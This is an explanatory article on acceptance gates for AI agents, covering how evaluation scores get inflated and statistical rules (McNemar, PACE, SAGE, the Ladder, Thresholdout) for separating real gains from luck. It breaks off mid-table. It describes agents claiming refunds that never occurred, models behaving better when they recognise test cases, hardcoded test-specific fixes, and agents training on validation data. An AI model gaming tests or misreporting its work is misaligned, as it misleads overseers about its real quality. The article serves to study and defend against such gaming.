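# Acceptance gates for AI systems: making them hard to game, and building test suites from real failures

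## What an acceptance gate is and what counts as gaming it

An acceptance gate is a rule that uses test results to decide whether a new version of an AI system (the candidate) replaces the current one (the incumbent), waits, or goes back to its developers. The team writes the rule before it sees the results. Software companies have long used a similar rule for ordinary programs, releasing a change only after it passes automatic tests. The practice is harder to apply to AI systems, because the same system can handle the same request well once and badly the next time, and because much of what people want from it, such as a fair reading of a policy or a civil tone, has no exact check. Gates are used for commercial chatbots, for the large general models that AI companies release, and for agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools, some of which rewrite their own instructions.

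### From a test case to a decision

For example, an online shop might use an AI agent for customer support. When a customer asks for a refund, the agent looks up the order, checks the customer's identity, reads the refund policy, and then issues the refund, declines it or passes the conversation to a member of staff. It may refund up to 100 dollars on its own. The team has changed the agent's instructions and must decide whether to deploy the changed agent.

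Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* supplies most of the vocabulary. A test case is one input with criteria for success, and each attempt at it is a trial. A grader is the code, model or person that judges the output. A suite is a set of cases that a team runs together. In one of the guide's examples, an agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer. One grader checks the database for a resolved ticket and a processed refund. Another searches the log for an identity check, a refund of no more than 100 dollars and a confirmation message. A language model grades the reply for empathy and clear explanation, and the conversation must end within ten turns. The database check matters because an agent can say that the refund has gone through when no refund exists.

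The team then has to combine the graders by setting a threshold for their weighted total score, requiring every grader to pass, or mixing the two. Weights are risky here, since a warm tone could make up for a missing identity check. The choice of cases matters as much. Anthropic advises teams to test both where a behaviour should occur and where it should not, a lesson it learned with web search, where it wanted the model to search only when it should. A refund suite containing only customers who deserve refunds would reward an agent that refunds everyone.

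Here is a small gate for the refund agent, written out in full.

1. Improvement: candidate and incumbent each get one trial on the same 200 conversations, which the developers have never seen. The cases that only the candidate passes must outnumber those that only the incumbent passes, by a margin that two equally good versions would produce less than 5% of the time.
2. Retention: the candidate gets three trials on each of 60 cases that earlier versions handled correctly. It must pass all three trials on at least 57 of them.
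3. Hard limits: in no trial does the agent refund more than 100 dollars, or refund a customer whose identity it has not verified.
4. Completeness: a condition without a result counts as not passed.

The team accepts the candidate if it meets every condition. The team rejects the candidate if the retention or hard-limit results show a failure, and holds it in all other cases. After a hold or a rejection, the incumbent stays in use.

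Suppose the incumbent passes 130 of the 200 conversations and the candidate passes 146, a rise from 65% to 73%. The candidate fixed 30 cases and broke 14. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the candidate would occur about 1.1% of the time, so the candidate meets the improvement condition. *AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that edits an agent's prompts and code automatically and bases each accept-or-discard decision on these two lists, the fixes and the regressions. The 14 broken cases are worth reading, but some will be due to chance. Two identical versions that each pass a case 70% of the time will show a false regression on it in 21% of comparisons.

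The outline of the refund gate comes from a real release gate in *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a paper about a small model trained on tasks it proposes itself. That gate includes an improvement test and limits any drop in accuracy to 5 percentage points on the suites of earlier releases and 2 points on a fixed suite of general tasks. A check that nobody measured counts as failed.

The middle outcome, hold, has precedents too. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) describes a production chat agent with three layers of tests. A layer that misses some of its conditions leads to a hold if its pass rate is at least 60%, and a lower rate in any layer blocks the release. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) logs "inconclusive" separately from "rejected", even though the incumbent stays in both cases, because developers need to know whether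 the candidate is bad or there is too little evidence. It also forbids running more tests until the answer changes, unless the sampling plan or the statistical method allowed for that from the start.

A version that passes the gate need not be released to everyone immediately. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes one workflow, with five reported deployments in customer support, in which a new version first passes the gate and then reaches customers in stages.

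### Capability suites, regression suites and reliability

The refund gate uses two suites with deliberately different expected pass rates. A capability suite holds tasks that the agent does not yet do well, so its pass rate starts low and the team works to raise it. A regression suite holds tasks that the agent already does, so its pass rate should be near 100%, and a fall means that something broke. Cases can move from the capability suite to the regression suite, which Anthropic calls graduation. For example, if the refund agent at first mishandles most orders that arrived in two parcels, those cases belong in the capability suite. Once it handles nearly all of them, they move to the regression suite to check that it still can.

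"Nearly all" needs a definition, because trials vary. Two measures are common. For a case on which the agent succeeds with probability p, and k independent trials:

- pass@k is the chance of at least one success, 1 − (1 − p)^k;
- pass^k is the chance that every trial succeeds, p^k.

For an agent with p at 75%, pass@3 is about 98% and pass^3 is about 42%. Pass@3 suits a programmer who can try several suggested fixes and keep the one that works. A shop needs pass^3, since each customer gets one conversation and expects it to go right. An agent that succeeded 75% of the time on every retention case would pass all three trials on about 25 of the 60. To average 57, it would need to succeed about 98.3% of the time.

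Real suites mix easy and hard cases, so a team should calculate pass^k for each case and then average the results, rather than raise the average pass rate to the power k. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) ran GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, five times on each of 50 simulated airline-service tasks. It succeeded in 29.6% of single trials, and on 8.0% of tasks it succeeded all five times. If every task had carried the same 29.6% chance, it would have succeeded all five times on only about 0.2% of tasks. So the model got a few tasks right reliably and many others only occasionally.

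### Gates that judge a version, and checks that block an action

Reddy and colleagues use "gate" in a different sense, for a small program that reads each proposed action and the current records and blocks the action if it breaks a rule. The airline tools in their study carry out any well-formed request, including one that company policy forbids, and 78% of the observed failures left the database wrong with no error message. After they added four such gates, success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. Nearly all of that gain came from the gate that stops ineligible cancellations, while another was right in only 5% of its interventions.

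Programs like these are runtime checks, which block single actions while the agent is working. An acceptance gate instead evaluates a whole version on a sample of cases before release. If the refund agent tries to send a customer 250 dollars, a runtime check can stop that payment, but it can't show whether the candidate is better than the incumbent. The acceptance gate tests that, but it can miss a bad refund that is too rare to appear in the sample. A shop that has both should test the candidate with the runtime check on, as it will be after release, and count the blocked attempts under the hard-limit condition. Otherwise a candidate that attempts forbidden refunds twice as often as the incumbent would look just as safe.

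### What counts as gaming

ΔM is the candidate's gain over the incumbent in gate score, and ΔQ is its gain in the quality the gate is meant to measure. For the refund agent, ΔQ is the change in the share of real refund conversations it handles correctly. Gaming is a rise in M without a matching rise in Q, and its size is ΔM − ΔQ. Teams can't observe Q directly, so they have to estimate this gap from fresh cases and records of real use.

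Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, formalize the distinction for people who adapt to a decision rule. Adaptation is gaming if it changes the decision but not the underlying quality, and improvement if it changes both. Their example is a company that screens programmers by their contributions to open-source software. If contributing makes people more skilled, applicants who contribute more to get hired are improving. If skill merely leads people to contribute, the extra contributions change only the hiring decision. The applicants' behavior is the same in both cases, so whether it is gaming or improvement depends on what causes what. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule to reward improvement requires solving that causal problem.

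Cheating is a narrower idea. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written by Hamin and Edelman for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, defines it as a model exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators built it. This definition covers only what the model does, but ΔM and ΔQ can diverge even when nobody cheats.

The underlying problem is usually called Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once authorities used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later popularised the wording "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) shows that the problem can arise even when nobody cheats. In its simplest model, the measured score is true quality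 plus random noise, and a rule accepts whatever scores above a threshold. High scorers tend to have both high quality and lucky noise, so their true quality is predictably lower than their score. Any inexact measure has this problem.

In the refund gate example, the measured gain of 8 points has a standard error of about 3.3 points, because one version passed and the other failed on 44 of the 200 cases. If the true gains of this team's candidates scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 4 points, a candidate that measures 8 points better is on average about 4.8 points better (the true variance is 60% of the total variance, and 60% of 8 is 4.8). The remaining 3.2 points are luck. "Gaming" is an odd word for this when the team is honest, but the shop is misled by the same amount whether or not the team intended it.

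The candidate in that example is still probably an improvement, which is a reason not to take the adage at face value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this the benign case. When quality and error both follow bell curves, and quality varies more than error, selecting for ever higher scores keeps raising true quality, even though score and quality become uncorrelated among the top scorers. They also construct a case where very large errors are more common and tend to accompany low quality. In that case, the same selection drives true quality to its minimum. Their proofs require scores that can grow without limit, which a score out of 200 cannot do, so the results carry over only loosely. To the extent that they do, they suggest that sampling luck exaggerates a team's gain, whereas a flawed grader can let through a candidate that is worse than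 the incumbent.

A gap between ΔM and ΔQ can open by four main routes, and a single release can involve several.

- Luck under repeated testing. A team that tries enough candidates will find one that passes by chance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that repeated evaluation and tuning can fit a model to a benchmark even when no test item has leaked into its training data.
- Weak graders. If the refund grader reads the agent's closing message and never looks at the payment records, "your refund is on its way" is enough to pass.
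- Choices made by the developer. The team might drop a dozen cases as unfair after seeing the results, or report the better of two runs. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists selective reporting, and tuning to the tastes of a benchmark's raters, among the ways in which scores come apart from ability.
- Recognition of the test by the model. If every test customer has an order number from the same made-up range, a model may pick up on it and follow the policy more carefully than it does with real customers.

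*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends tracing one recently accepted change from its origin to its release to find ways the gate could be gamed. For each score or approval that could have decided acceptance on its own, the team records who produces it, what can affect it, who owns its threshold and whether the verdict is available to a retry.

### Two hard cases

Suppose the team sees that the agent is weak on partial refunds and trains it on a few thousand practice conversations about them, and the score on partial refunds goes up. The team has aimed at the test, but it has not gamed the gate if customers who are owed partial refunds now get them correctly at a rate that matches the score. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) points to the long experience of human testing with coaching, exposed test items and teaching to the test, and concludes that a score keeps its value only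 while it reflects the ability and not adaptation to the format. Here, adapting to the format might mean learning the stock phrases that test customers use. To separate the two, someone who has not seen the practice material can write new partial-refund cases. If the score rose 8 points on the original cases but only 5 on the new ones, then (leaving sampling noise aside) 5 points are improvement and 3 are gaming, whatever the team intended.

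Now suppose that one test case involves order 48213, which the agent keeps refunding against policy, and a developer adds an instruction to decline any refund on that order. The case then passes. It makes up half a percent of the suite because it represents a whole kind of request, but the instruction doesn't help with any other request of that kind. ΔM is therefore half a point, while ΔQ is practically zero.

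Computer-chip benchmarks have long had rules against gaming. SPEC, the industry body behind a widely used set of processor tests, calls optimisations that target a particular benchmark "benchmark specials" and bans them from published results. Earlier SPEC rules required optimisations to speed up a class of programs larger than the benchmark suite. According to Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks*, SPEC attached a disqualifying note to more than 2,600 results because Intel's compiler, the program that translates source code for the processor, used prior knowledge of one benchmark. The optimisation may have raised an overall score by 9%.

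SPEC's current rules for its 2026 suites come close to a working test for gaming. A method is a "special" if information specific to the benchmark, such as its name, triggers it. It is not a special if it speeds up at least one independently written, real-world piece of code by more than 1.75%, comparing the median of ten runs with the method on and off. If a method meets both conditions or neither, the decision depends on softer criteria and human judgement. SPEC does let testers try many compiler settings on the benchmark and keep the best. In an AI gate, the same freedom would allow gaming by repeated testing.

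The same reasoning shows how to fix the refund agent. Suppose order 48213 went wrong because the customer had paid with a gift card, and policy excludes gift cards from cash refunds. An instruction to decline cash refunds on gift-card orders also passes the test case, and it applies to every real customer who paid with a gift card. Both instructions give the same result on the original case, but a second case with a gift card and a different order number would distinguish them.

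## Why a test set loses value when it is reused

A second gift-card case can distinguish between the two instructions only if the developer did not use it to choose between them. If the developer rewrites the instruction six times and keeps the wording that passes both cases, those passes are weaker evidence of how it will handle other customers with gift cards, because the developer used both cases to choose it. A whole test suite loses value in the same way through adaptive reuse. Each time a team uses a result to decide what to keep or try next, a little information about those particular cases goes into the next version. This happens even if no developer ever reads a case, because the scores carry that information.

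### Twenty candidates and forty cases

Suppose a team's gate tests every version of an agent on the same 40 refund conversations, and each version handles 70% of real conversations correctly. A score on 40 cases has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 40), or about 7 points, so scores of 63% and 77% would both be common. The team tries 20 versions and keeps the one with the highest score. If the 20 sampling errors are independent, the highest score is on average about 1.8 standard errors above the true rate. The chosen version therefore scores about 83%, which is 13 points above the 70% it will achieve with real customers.

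The assumption that scores are independent is unlikely to hold, because versions of one agent tend to fail the same conversations. If their scores correlate at 0.75, the winner's expected advantage over the average version halves, to 6 or 7 points. That is still more than most real changes to a prompt will achieve.

### Questions fixed in advance and questions that follow the answers

Testing many versions takes fairly few extra cases if the team fixes all the versions before it runs the test. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from the standard bound. If the n cases are independent random draws from real use, the chance that any of the k versions' measured scores differs from its true score by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). To keep every error to at most 5 points with 95% confidence, the bound requires about 740 cases for one version, 1,340 for 20 versions and 2,120 for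 1,000 versions.

The bound no longer applies once the choice of a version depends on how earlier versions scored. Blum and Hardt show how badly it can fail with an attack that requires no skill. Suppose a test set has 200 refund requests, each with a hidden correct answer of "approve" or "decline". An attacker fills in 200 answer sheets by flipping coins, submits them all, and discards every sheet that gets half or fewer right. For each request, the attacker then gives the answer that most of the remaining sheets give. Each remaining sheet matches slightly more than half of the hidden answers, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. By a normal approximation, the combined sheet scores about 71% on the hidden answers, while the best single coin-flip sheet scores about 60%. With 1,000 sheets, the figures are about 90% and 61%, although all of these sheets have a true accuracy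 of 50%.

Picking the best of k fixed versions produces an error on the order of √(log k / n), whereas combining the feedback can produce an error on the order of √(k/n).

The bound has to cover every version the team could have ended up with, and choosing each version based on earlier scores multiplies the possibilities. On 40 cases a score can take 41 values, so 20 rounds of scores allow up to 41^20 different histories, each of which might lead to a different next version. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows more generally that k bits of feedback allow at most 2^k histories, and that the chance of a misleading result rises by at most that factor. A team can therefore ask many questions safely if the answers reveal little about the hidden cases.

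### Thresholdout and the Ladder

Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm, Thresholdout, that controls the team's access to the hidden cases. It takes an open set that the team can study freely, a hidden set (the holdout), a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B. For each version the team submits, Thresholdout does the following:

1. If the budget has run out, it gives no answer.
2. It computes the average score on the open set and on the hidden set, and compares the gap between them with T plus random noise.
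3. If the gap is within the noisy threshold, it returns the open-set score. The team learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
4. If the gap is larger, it returns the hidden-set score plus noise, takes one unit off the budget and draws new noise for the threshold.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without exposing any member. With the right amount of noise, replacing one hidden test case barely changes the probability of any answer, so no later version of the system can depend much on any one case.

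For m adaptively chosen questions, the guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the truth, as long as fewer than B of the submitted versions have an open-set score that is off by more than τ/2. The hidden cases must be independent draws from real use, and each score must lie between 0 and 1. The number of hidden cases needed is on the order of ln(m/β)/τ², times the smaller of B and √(B·ln(ln(m/β)/τ)). Because m appears only inside logarithms, this number grows slowly as questions are added, but the theorem's constants are large. With those constants, 100 questions, a budget B of 10, an error τ of 5 points and 95% confidence require about 55 million hidden cases.

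Dwork and colleagues did not intend those settings for practice, and they used much lighter ones in a simulation. They generated 10,000 open and 10,000 hidden examples with random labels, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. An analyst picked the 500 input variables that seemed to predict the label on both sets and built a classifier from them. With ordinary reuse of the hidden set, the reported accuracy was over 63%. With Thresholdout, the false gain disappeared. In a second simulation, where 20 variables did carry a weak signal, the analyst still found a good classifier with Thresholdout.

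Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler. The evaluator reports a new score, rounded to a multiple of a set margin η, only if it beats the best score so far by at least η. Otherwise the evaluator repeats the old best. With a margin of 5 points, there can be only about 20 new reports however many versions people submit, which keeps the number of possible histories manageable. The error in the reported best score is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), however participants choose their versions. No method can guarantee an error of a lower order than √(log k / n), even when the versions are fixed in advance. The Ladder's guarantee again assumes independent cases and bounded scores. It covers only the best score so far, so a version that fails to beat that score by the margin gets no estimate.

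Blum and Hardt ran their coin-flip attack against 4,000 hidden labels. The attack strongly inflated the score under the method used by Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, but only slightly under the Ladder. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The Ladder's ranking hardly differed from Kaggle's because the contestants had not overfitted much.

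### What happened on heavily used benchmarks

By 2018, researchers had spent years tuning image classifiers against the same public test sets, which in theory could have caused severe overfitting. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets, closely following the original procedures, for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs (*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, 2018), and ImageNet, a larger collection (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet. But the models ranked in almost the same order, and each point gained on the old test sets corresponded to more than a point on the new ones. Gains from overfitting should have shrunk on the new sets, so the drop more likely occurred because the new photographs were somewhat harder.

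*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared two rankings from each of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. Contestants could check the public ranking throughout, while the final ranking was based on cases that the organisers used once. The paper found "little evidence of substantial overfitting".

Several things can limit the damage from reusing a test set. Similar models make similar mistakes, so a thousand submissions may amount to far fewer independent attempts. Guessing attacks gain less when each case has many possible answers. Blum and Hardt also suggest that people who react only to clear improvements are already following something like the Ladder algorithm.

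### What 2026 adds for language models and agents

All of that evidence predates modern language models, and most of it comes from test sets with thousands of cases. Four papers from 2026 show how much of it still applies.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the inflation in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. In each run they trained 30 models with randomly chosen training settings, then compared the model that scored best on the test set with the one that scored best on a separate validation set. Choosing on the test set raised the reported accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on a much smaller language task, judging whether two sentences are paraphrases. Rankings barely changed because every architecture gained about the same amount, which is reassuring for leaderboards where everyone tunes in the same way. But a team using a gate may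 have tuned the candidate on the gate's cases far more than it ever tuned the incumbent, and then the inflation counts as improvement. The study's searches were also random, so earlier scores didn't guide later choices of settings, and the largest model had only 142 million parameters.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested searches that do learn. They had agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus develop models for eight tasks, from census data to language modelling, with up to several hundred rounds of feedback from a validation set. Performance on hidden data kept pace with the validation scores on all eight. A second agent, given only a 32-token description of the strategy (a few dozen words at most) and no access to the validation set, matched the first to within 5% at 38 of 41 checkpoints. This suggests that the winning strategies were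 short, general recipes that contained little detail specific to the validation data. The validation sets were large, though, with at least 5,000 examples each. With 5,000 examples, the best of 20 independent candidates with 70% true accuracy would score only about 1.2 points too high.

By contrast, *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) used a fixed set of 40 problems. It let small language models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters) revise their own instructions and keep any revision that scored higher on that set. When no large improvement was available, the models accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of these brought no gain on a separate set of 120 problems. The weakest model ended 4.9 points worse. Some of the noise came from random variation in the models' answers, and 120 problems are not many for an audit, but the result is close to the prediction calculated for the 40 refund conversations.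 The paper's remedy is a sequential test, which the next section covers with the decision rules.

Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, found a weakness in the explanation that people behave like the Ladder. Language models compete on many criteria at once, and a version that sets no overall record may still set one for some weighting of accuracy, safety and cost. Each such record releases new information. If users may choose any weighting, the number of test cases needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria. With on the order of log k criteria, it reaches the √k growth of general adaptive questioning.

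Allouah and Duchi then tested an attack on stored results from four language-model benchmarks. The attacker submitted thousands of random rules for sending each question to one of two models, then combined the rules that did well. When the attacker saw only overall scores that set a new record, the combined rule came first on the reused cases but not on held-out ones in 48.5% of trials on average. The figure was 95.2% when the attacker also saw the task scores of every rule that no earlier rule had beaten on all tasks. This was a deliberate attack with up to 32,768 submissions, and they leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development. Even so, a team that publishes a dashboard with ten scores for every candidate reveals more than it needs to.

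### Contamination

Reuse differs from contamination, in which test items enter the model's training data or instructions. A model may have memorised a public benchmark from the web, or a developer may paste a failed test conversation into the agent's instructions as an example. Hiding the test set prevents contamination, but developers can still reuse the set by tuning the system to its scores. A larger test set reduces the error from reuse, because that error comes from chance. It doesn't help with contamination if the extra cases have leaked too, which can happen in a single leak.

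In a separate experiment, Bertran and colleagues gave their agents full access to the validation examples and told them to maximise validation accuracy by any means. Many agents trained directly on those examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on hidden data. A fresh agent working from a 128-token description could not reproduce the advantage in any of those 38 cases. It also fell short at 6 of the other 64 checkpoints, so a team could use this to test for contamination, with some false alarms.

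Limiting feedback and descriptions is useless if the underlying model memorised the validation data during its original training, because it can then exploit the data without either. Bertran and colleagues think such memorisation is unlikely in their experiments, because the agents improved gradually and did worse when the descriptions became very short. They recommend using data collected after the model's training ended as the more direct check.

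### What each remedy costs

The table shows how many cases a test set needs, under the worst-case formulas, for a score to be within 10 points of the true score with 95% confidence. The Ladder column uses a margin of 5 points and covers only the best score so far.

| Decisions | One set, all versions fixed in advance | One set with the Ladder | New cases for every decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 330 | 33,000 | 6,700 |
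| 100 | 410 | 40,000 | 41,000 |
| 1,000 | 530 | 50,000 | 530,000 |

For up to about 100 decisions, collecting new cases each time takes fewer cases in total than relying on the Ladder's guarantee. But a stricter version of the Ladder needs far fewer. In one of their setups, Bertran and colleagues told the agent only whether each model beat the best so far, and allowed at most 50 attempts and 7 improvements. With 5,000 cases, the guaranteed limit on the error rises from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh. By the same formula, about 1,100 cases are enough to keep the error within 10 points, whereas collecting new cases for each of 50 decisions would take about 19,000.

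Coarse feedback of this kind requires no extra cases, and on all eight tasks the agents that received one bit per attempt did at least as well as those that saw full scores. For the refund gate with its 200 conversations, a full list of passes and failures contains up to 200 bits, the total score fewer than 8, and a verdict of accept, hold or reject fewer than 2. But developers can't repair failures they can't see, so the team needs a separate open set for diagnosis. Once the developers have read the 14 conversations that the candidate broke, those conversations belong in the open set. Replacing only those 14 would bias the hidden set towards conversations that the candidate handles well, so it is safer to retire the whole batch, including the passes.

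A larger test set is the most predictable remedy. Four times as many cases halve the error, and with about 1,800 cases the best of 20 independent candidates scores only 2 points too high. ZayxShawn objects that this only postpones the problem for an agent that keeps revising itself, because the number of comparisons grows without end. That is right in the worst case, but for a team that simply picks the top scorer, the inflation grows slowly, rising by about three quarters when the number of candidates goes from 20 to 1,000.

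Limiting the number of queries doesn't use up test cases either, but it slows the team down. The limit also has to apply to everyone together, because five teams in one company with ten queries each have fifty between them if they share results. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) extends the Ladder's analysis to a participant with several accounts, and finds that the number of cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

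Rotation spreads the work of making new cases over time. The team might move a quarter of the hidden set to the open set after each release and replace it with new cases. LiveBench, a language-model benchmark, refreshes its questions regularly, mainly to limit contamination. But new cases start to lose value from their first use. Fregonara and colleagues found that the advantage from tuning on the old CIFAR-10 test data vanished on a replacement set of 2,000 images, but tuning on the replacement set itself gave a new advantage of about 0.4 points.

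Using entirely new cases for every decision gives the strongest protection but takes the most work. A shop with a busy support agent has a steady supply of new conversations, so most of the work is deciding what the right outcome of each one was. New cases can also differ in difficulty from the old ones, as they did in the ImageNet replication. A candidate may score lower on this month's conversations than the incumbent did on last year's only because the new ones are harder, so the team has to run both versions on the new cases.

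## Decision rules that separate real gains from luck

After running both versions on the same new cases, the team has to decide how large a difference in scores should count. The most common rule is to accept the candidate if its score is higher. Papers on self-improving agents call this greedy acceptance.

### When any higher score is enough

If the candidate is identical to the incumbent, its score is as likely to be higher as lower, so greedy acceptance lets it through with probability (1 − π)/2, where π is the probability of a tie. *Masked Erosion* (2026), a study of acceptance gates for self-improving agents, gives this formula. On 40 refund conversations that each version passes 70% of the time, the two versions tie about 10% of the time, so a change that does nothing gets through about 45% of the time. A team that tries 20 such changes, running both versions afresh each time, will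 accept about nine of them.

The team could store the incumbent's score instead of running it again. It would then accept only two or three of the 20, because each new version has to beat the best score so far. But that best score is probably a lucky one, and a candidate that really is better may fail to beat it. The team could instead split the cases into two halves and accept the candidate if neither half gets worse and at least one improves. A candidate identical to the incumbent can still pass up to a third of the time, according to the formula in *Masked Erosion*.

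Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, measured the effect with current models. Their agents spent 30 rounds revising their own instructions, memory and workflow for three benchmarks in question answering and programming, and each candidate was tested on up to 40 cases. Under greedy acceptance, on average, 46% of accepted changes brought no gain on 300 separate test cases. Within each run, the largest drop from an earlier test score to a later one averaged 5 points.

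### Counting only the cases that changed

A paired comparison uses more of the information in the results. In the refund example, the two versions had different results on 44 of the 200 conversations. The candidate alone passed 30 of these (its wins), and the incumbent alone passed 14 (the candidate's losses, or regressions). Only these 44 conversations are evidence of which version is better, because both versions passed 116 of the other 156 and both failed the remaining 40.

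McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, treats each changed case as a coin flip. If the versions are equally good, a win and a loss are equally likely, so with w wins and ℓ losses the one-sided p-value is the chance of at least w heads in w + ℓ fair flips. For the refund candidate, this is the 1.1% given earlier. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, uses the two-sided version to compare its model with Llama 3.1 8B word by word. With many changed cases, a quick approximation is to check whether (w − ℓ)²/(w + ℓ), which is 5.8 here, exceeds 3.84, the threshold for significance at the two-sided 5% level.

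If the team had tested the two versions on separate sets of 200 conversations and got the same scores, 65% and 73%, a gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Pairing makes a real difference easier to detect because a hard conversation is equally hard for both versions. It doesn't remove the variation between repeated trials, and it needs independent cases, so a team can't count 200 cases as 600 by running each one three times.

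Counting broken cases separately goes back at least to work on image classifiers. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls them negative flips and defines the negative flip rate as the share of all cases that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. In the refund example, the rate is 14 out of 200, or 7%, even though overall accuracy rose by 8 points. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) presents a training method that makes negative flips rarer.

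### PACE: betting on the changed cases

McNemar's test has a practical drawback. The team must choose the number of cases in advance and look at the result once. If it checks after every case and stops as soon as p falls below 5%, it will accept useless candidates much more than 5% of the time. PACE, which ZayxShawn published in June 2026, lets the team check as often as it likes. It works like a series of bets on the candidate:

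1. Start with one unit of imaginary money, E = 1, and choose a bet b between 0 and 1.
2. Run both versions on the next case. If both pass or both fail, move on.
3. If only the candidate passes, multiply E by 1 + b. If only the incumbent passes, multiply E by 1 − b.
4. Accept the candidate as soon as E reaches 1/α. If the cases run out first, keep the incumbent.

If a candidate is no better than the incumbent, a win is at most as likely as a loss. The average multiplier is then at most ½(1 + b) + ½(1 − b) = 1, so E doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, a quantity that starts at 1, never goes below zero and never grows on average has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. Suppose a bettor starts with one unit and stops on reaching 20. If the bettor reached 20 more than 5% of the time, they would hold more than one unit on average, which is impossible with fair bets. The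 limit applies to the whole sequence of bets, so checking E after every case doesn't raise the probability of a false pass above α.

ZayxShawn uses b = 0.5 and α = 0.05, so a win multiplies E by 1.5, a loss halves it, and the target is 20. Eight straight wins are enough, because 1.5^8 is about 25.6, while 1.5^7 is only 17.1. With one loss, the candidate needs ten wins, because nine would leave E at 19.2. McNemar's test on a fixed set needs only five straight wins, so being able to check early requires three more. The refund candidate's 30 wins and 14 losses would leave E at about 11.7, and PACE would reject it unless E had reached 20 earlier in the sequence. Even the best fixed bet in hindsight, about 0.36, would leave E at 19.6.

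The size of the bet also affects which gains the test can find. At b = 0.5, E tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of the changed cases. A candidate that wins 60% of them is better than the incumbent, but its E tends to shrink as results come in, so a larger test set would hardly help. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a framework for systems that modify themselves, runs bets of several sizes side by side and averages their E values. The small bets let the test find small gains, while the large bets still find large gains quickly. Ville's inequality still holds for the average.

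ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models, using 40 problems for the decisions and 120 for the audit, as described earlier. In a controlled experiment with five runs per model, the agent started with one harmful instruction, and removing it was the only large improvement available. Greedy acceptance made 3.0 to 3.4 changes per run, of which 30% to 42% brought no gain in the audit. PACE made one change per run, which was to remove the harmful instruction. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both rules raised the score by 57 points. With the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE gained 74 points with a standard deviation of 4 across runs, while greedy acceptance gained 54 points with a standard deviation of 30.

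In the experiment without a large improvement to find, greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, while PACE averaged between 0 and 0.3. A McNemar-style test with a fixed number of cases did about as well in both experiments, so most of the protection came from applying a statistical test to the cases whose results changed. The betting mainly reduced the number of evaluations. PACE used about 18% fewer than greedy acceptance in the controlled experiment because it could stop early.

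This is one independent author's work on small models from a single family, with three to five runs per result. The guarantee covers each decision separately, so a team that tests 100 useless candidates can expect up to five false accepts. It can expect more if earlier results on the same 40 cases helped shape the candidates, because a useless candidate is then no longer equally likely to win or lose a case.

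### SAGE: making broken cases count for more

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, a paper from September 2026, consider agents that edit a document containing their own working instructions. They argue that breaking a case the agent could already solve does more harm than failing to fix a new one, so they give each loss a weight λ of at least 1. Their gate accepts an edit only if it meets three conditions:

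- the weighted gain, w − λℓ, is positive;
- an exact binomial test on the changed cases gives a p-value below α;
- the edit breaks no more than a set share of the cases that the incumbent solves.

With weight λ, a candidate breaks even when it wins a share λ/(1 + λ) of the changed cases. The p-value is the chance of at least w wins in w + ℓ flips of a coin that lands on "win" with that probability. At λ = 1 the coin is fair and the test is McNemar's. The formula printed in the paper counts only outcomes with more than w wins, which must be a slip, because it would give p = 0 to a candidate with a single win and no losses. The paper's statement that p is 1 when no case changes is also true only if the formula counts "at least w".

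At λ = 2, the coin lands on "win" two thirds of the time. A candidate with eight wins and no losses passes at the 5% level, since p = (2/3)^8, or 3.9%, but one with seven wins and no losses fails, since p is 5.9%. The table shows how many wins a candidate needs under each test at that level.

| Losses | McNemar's test, fixed set | PACE, bet of 0.5 | SAGE's binomial test, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
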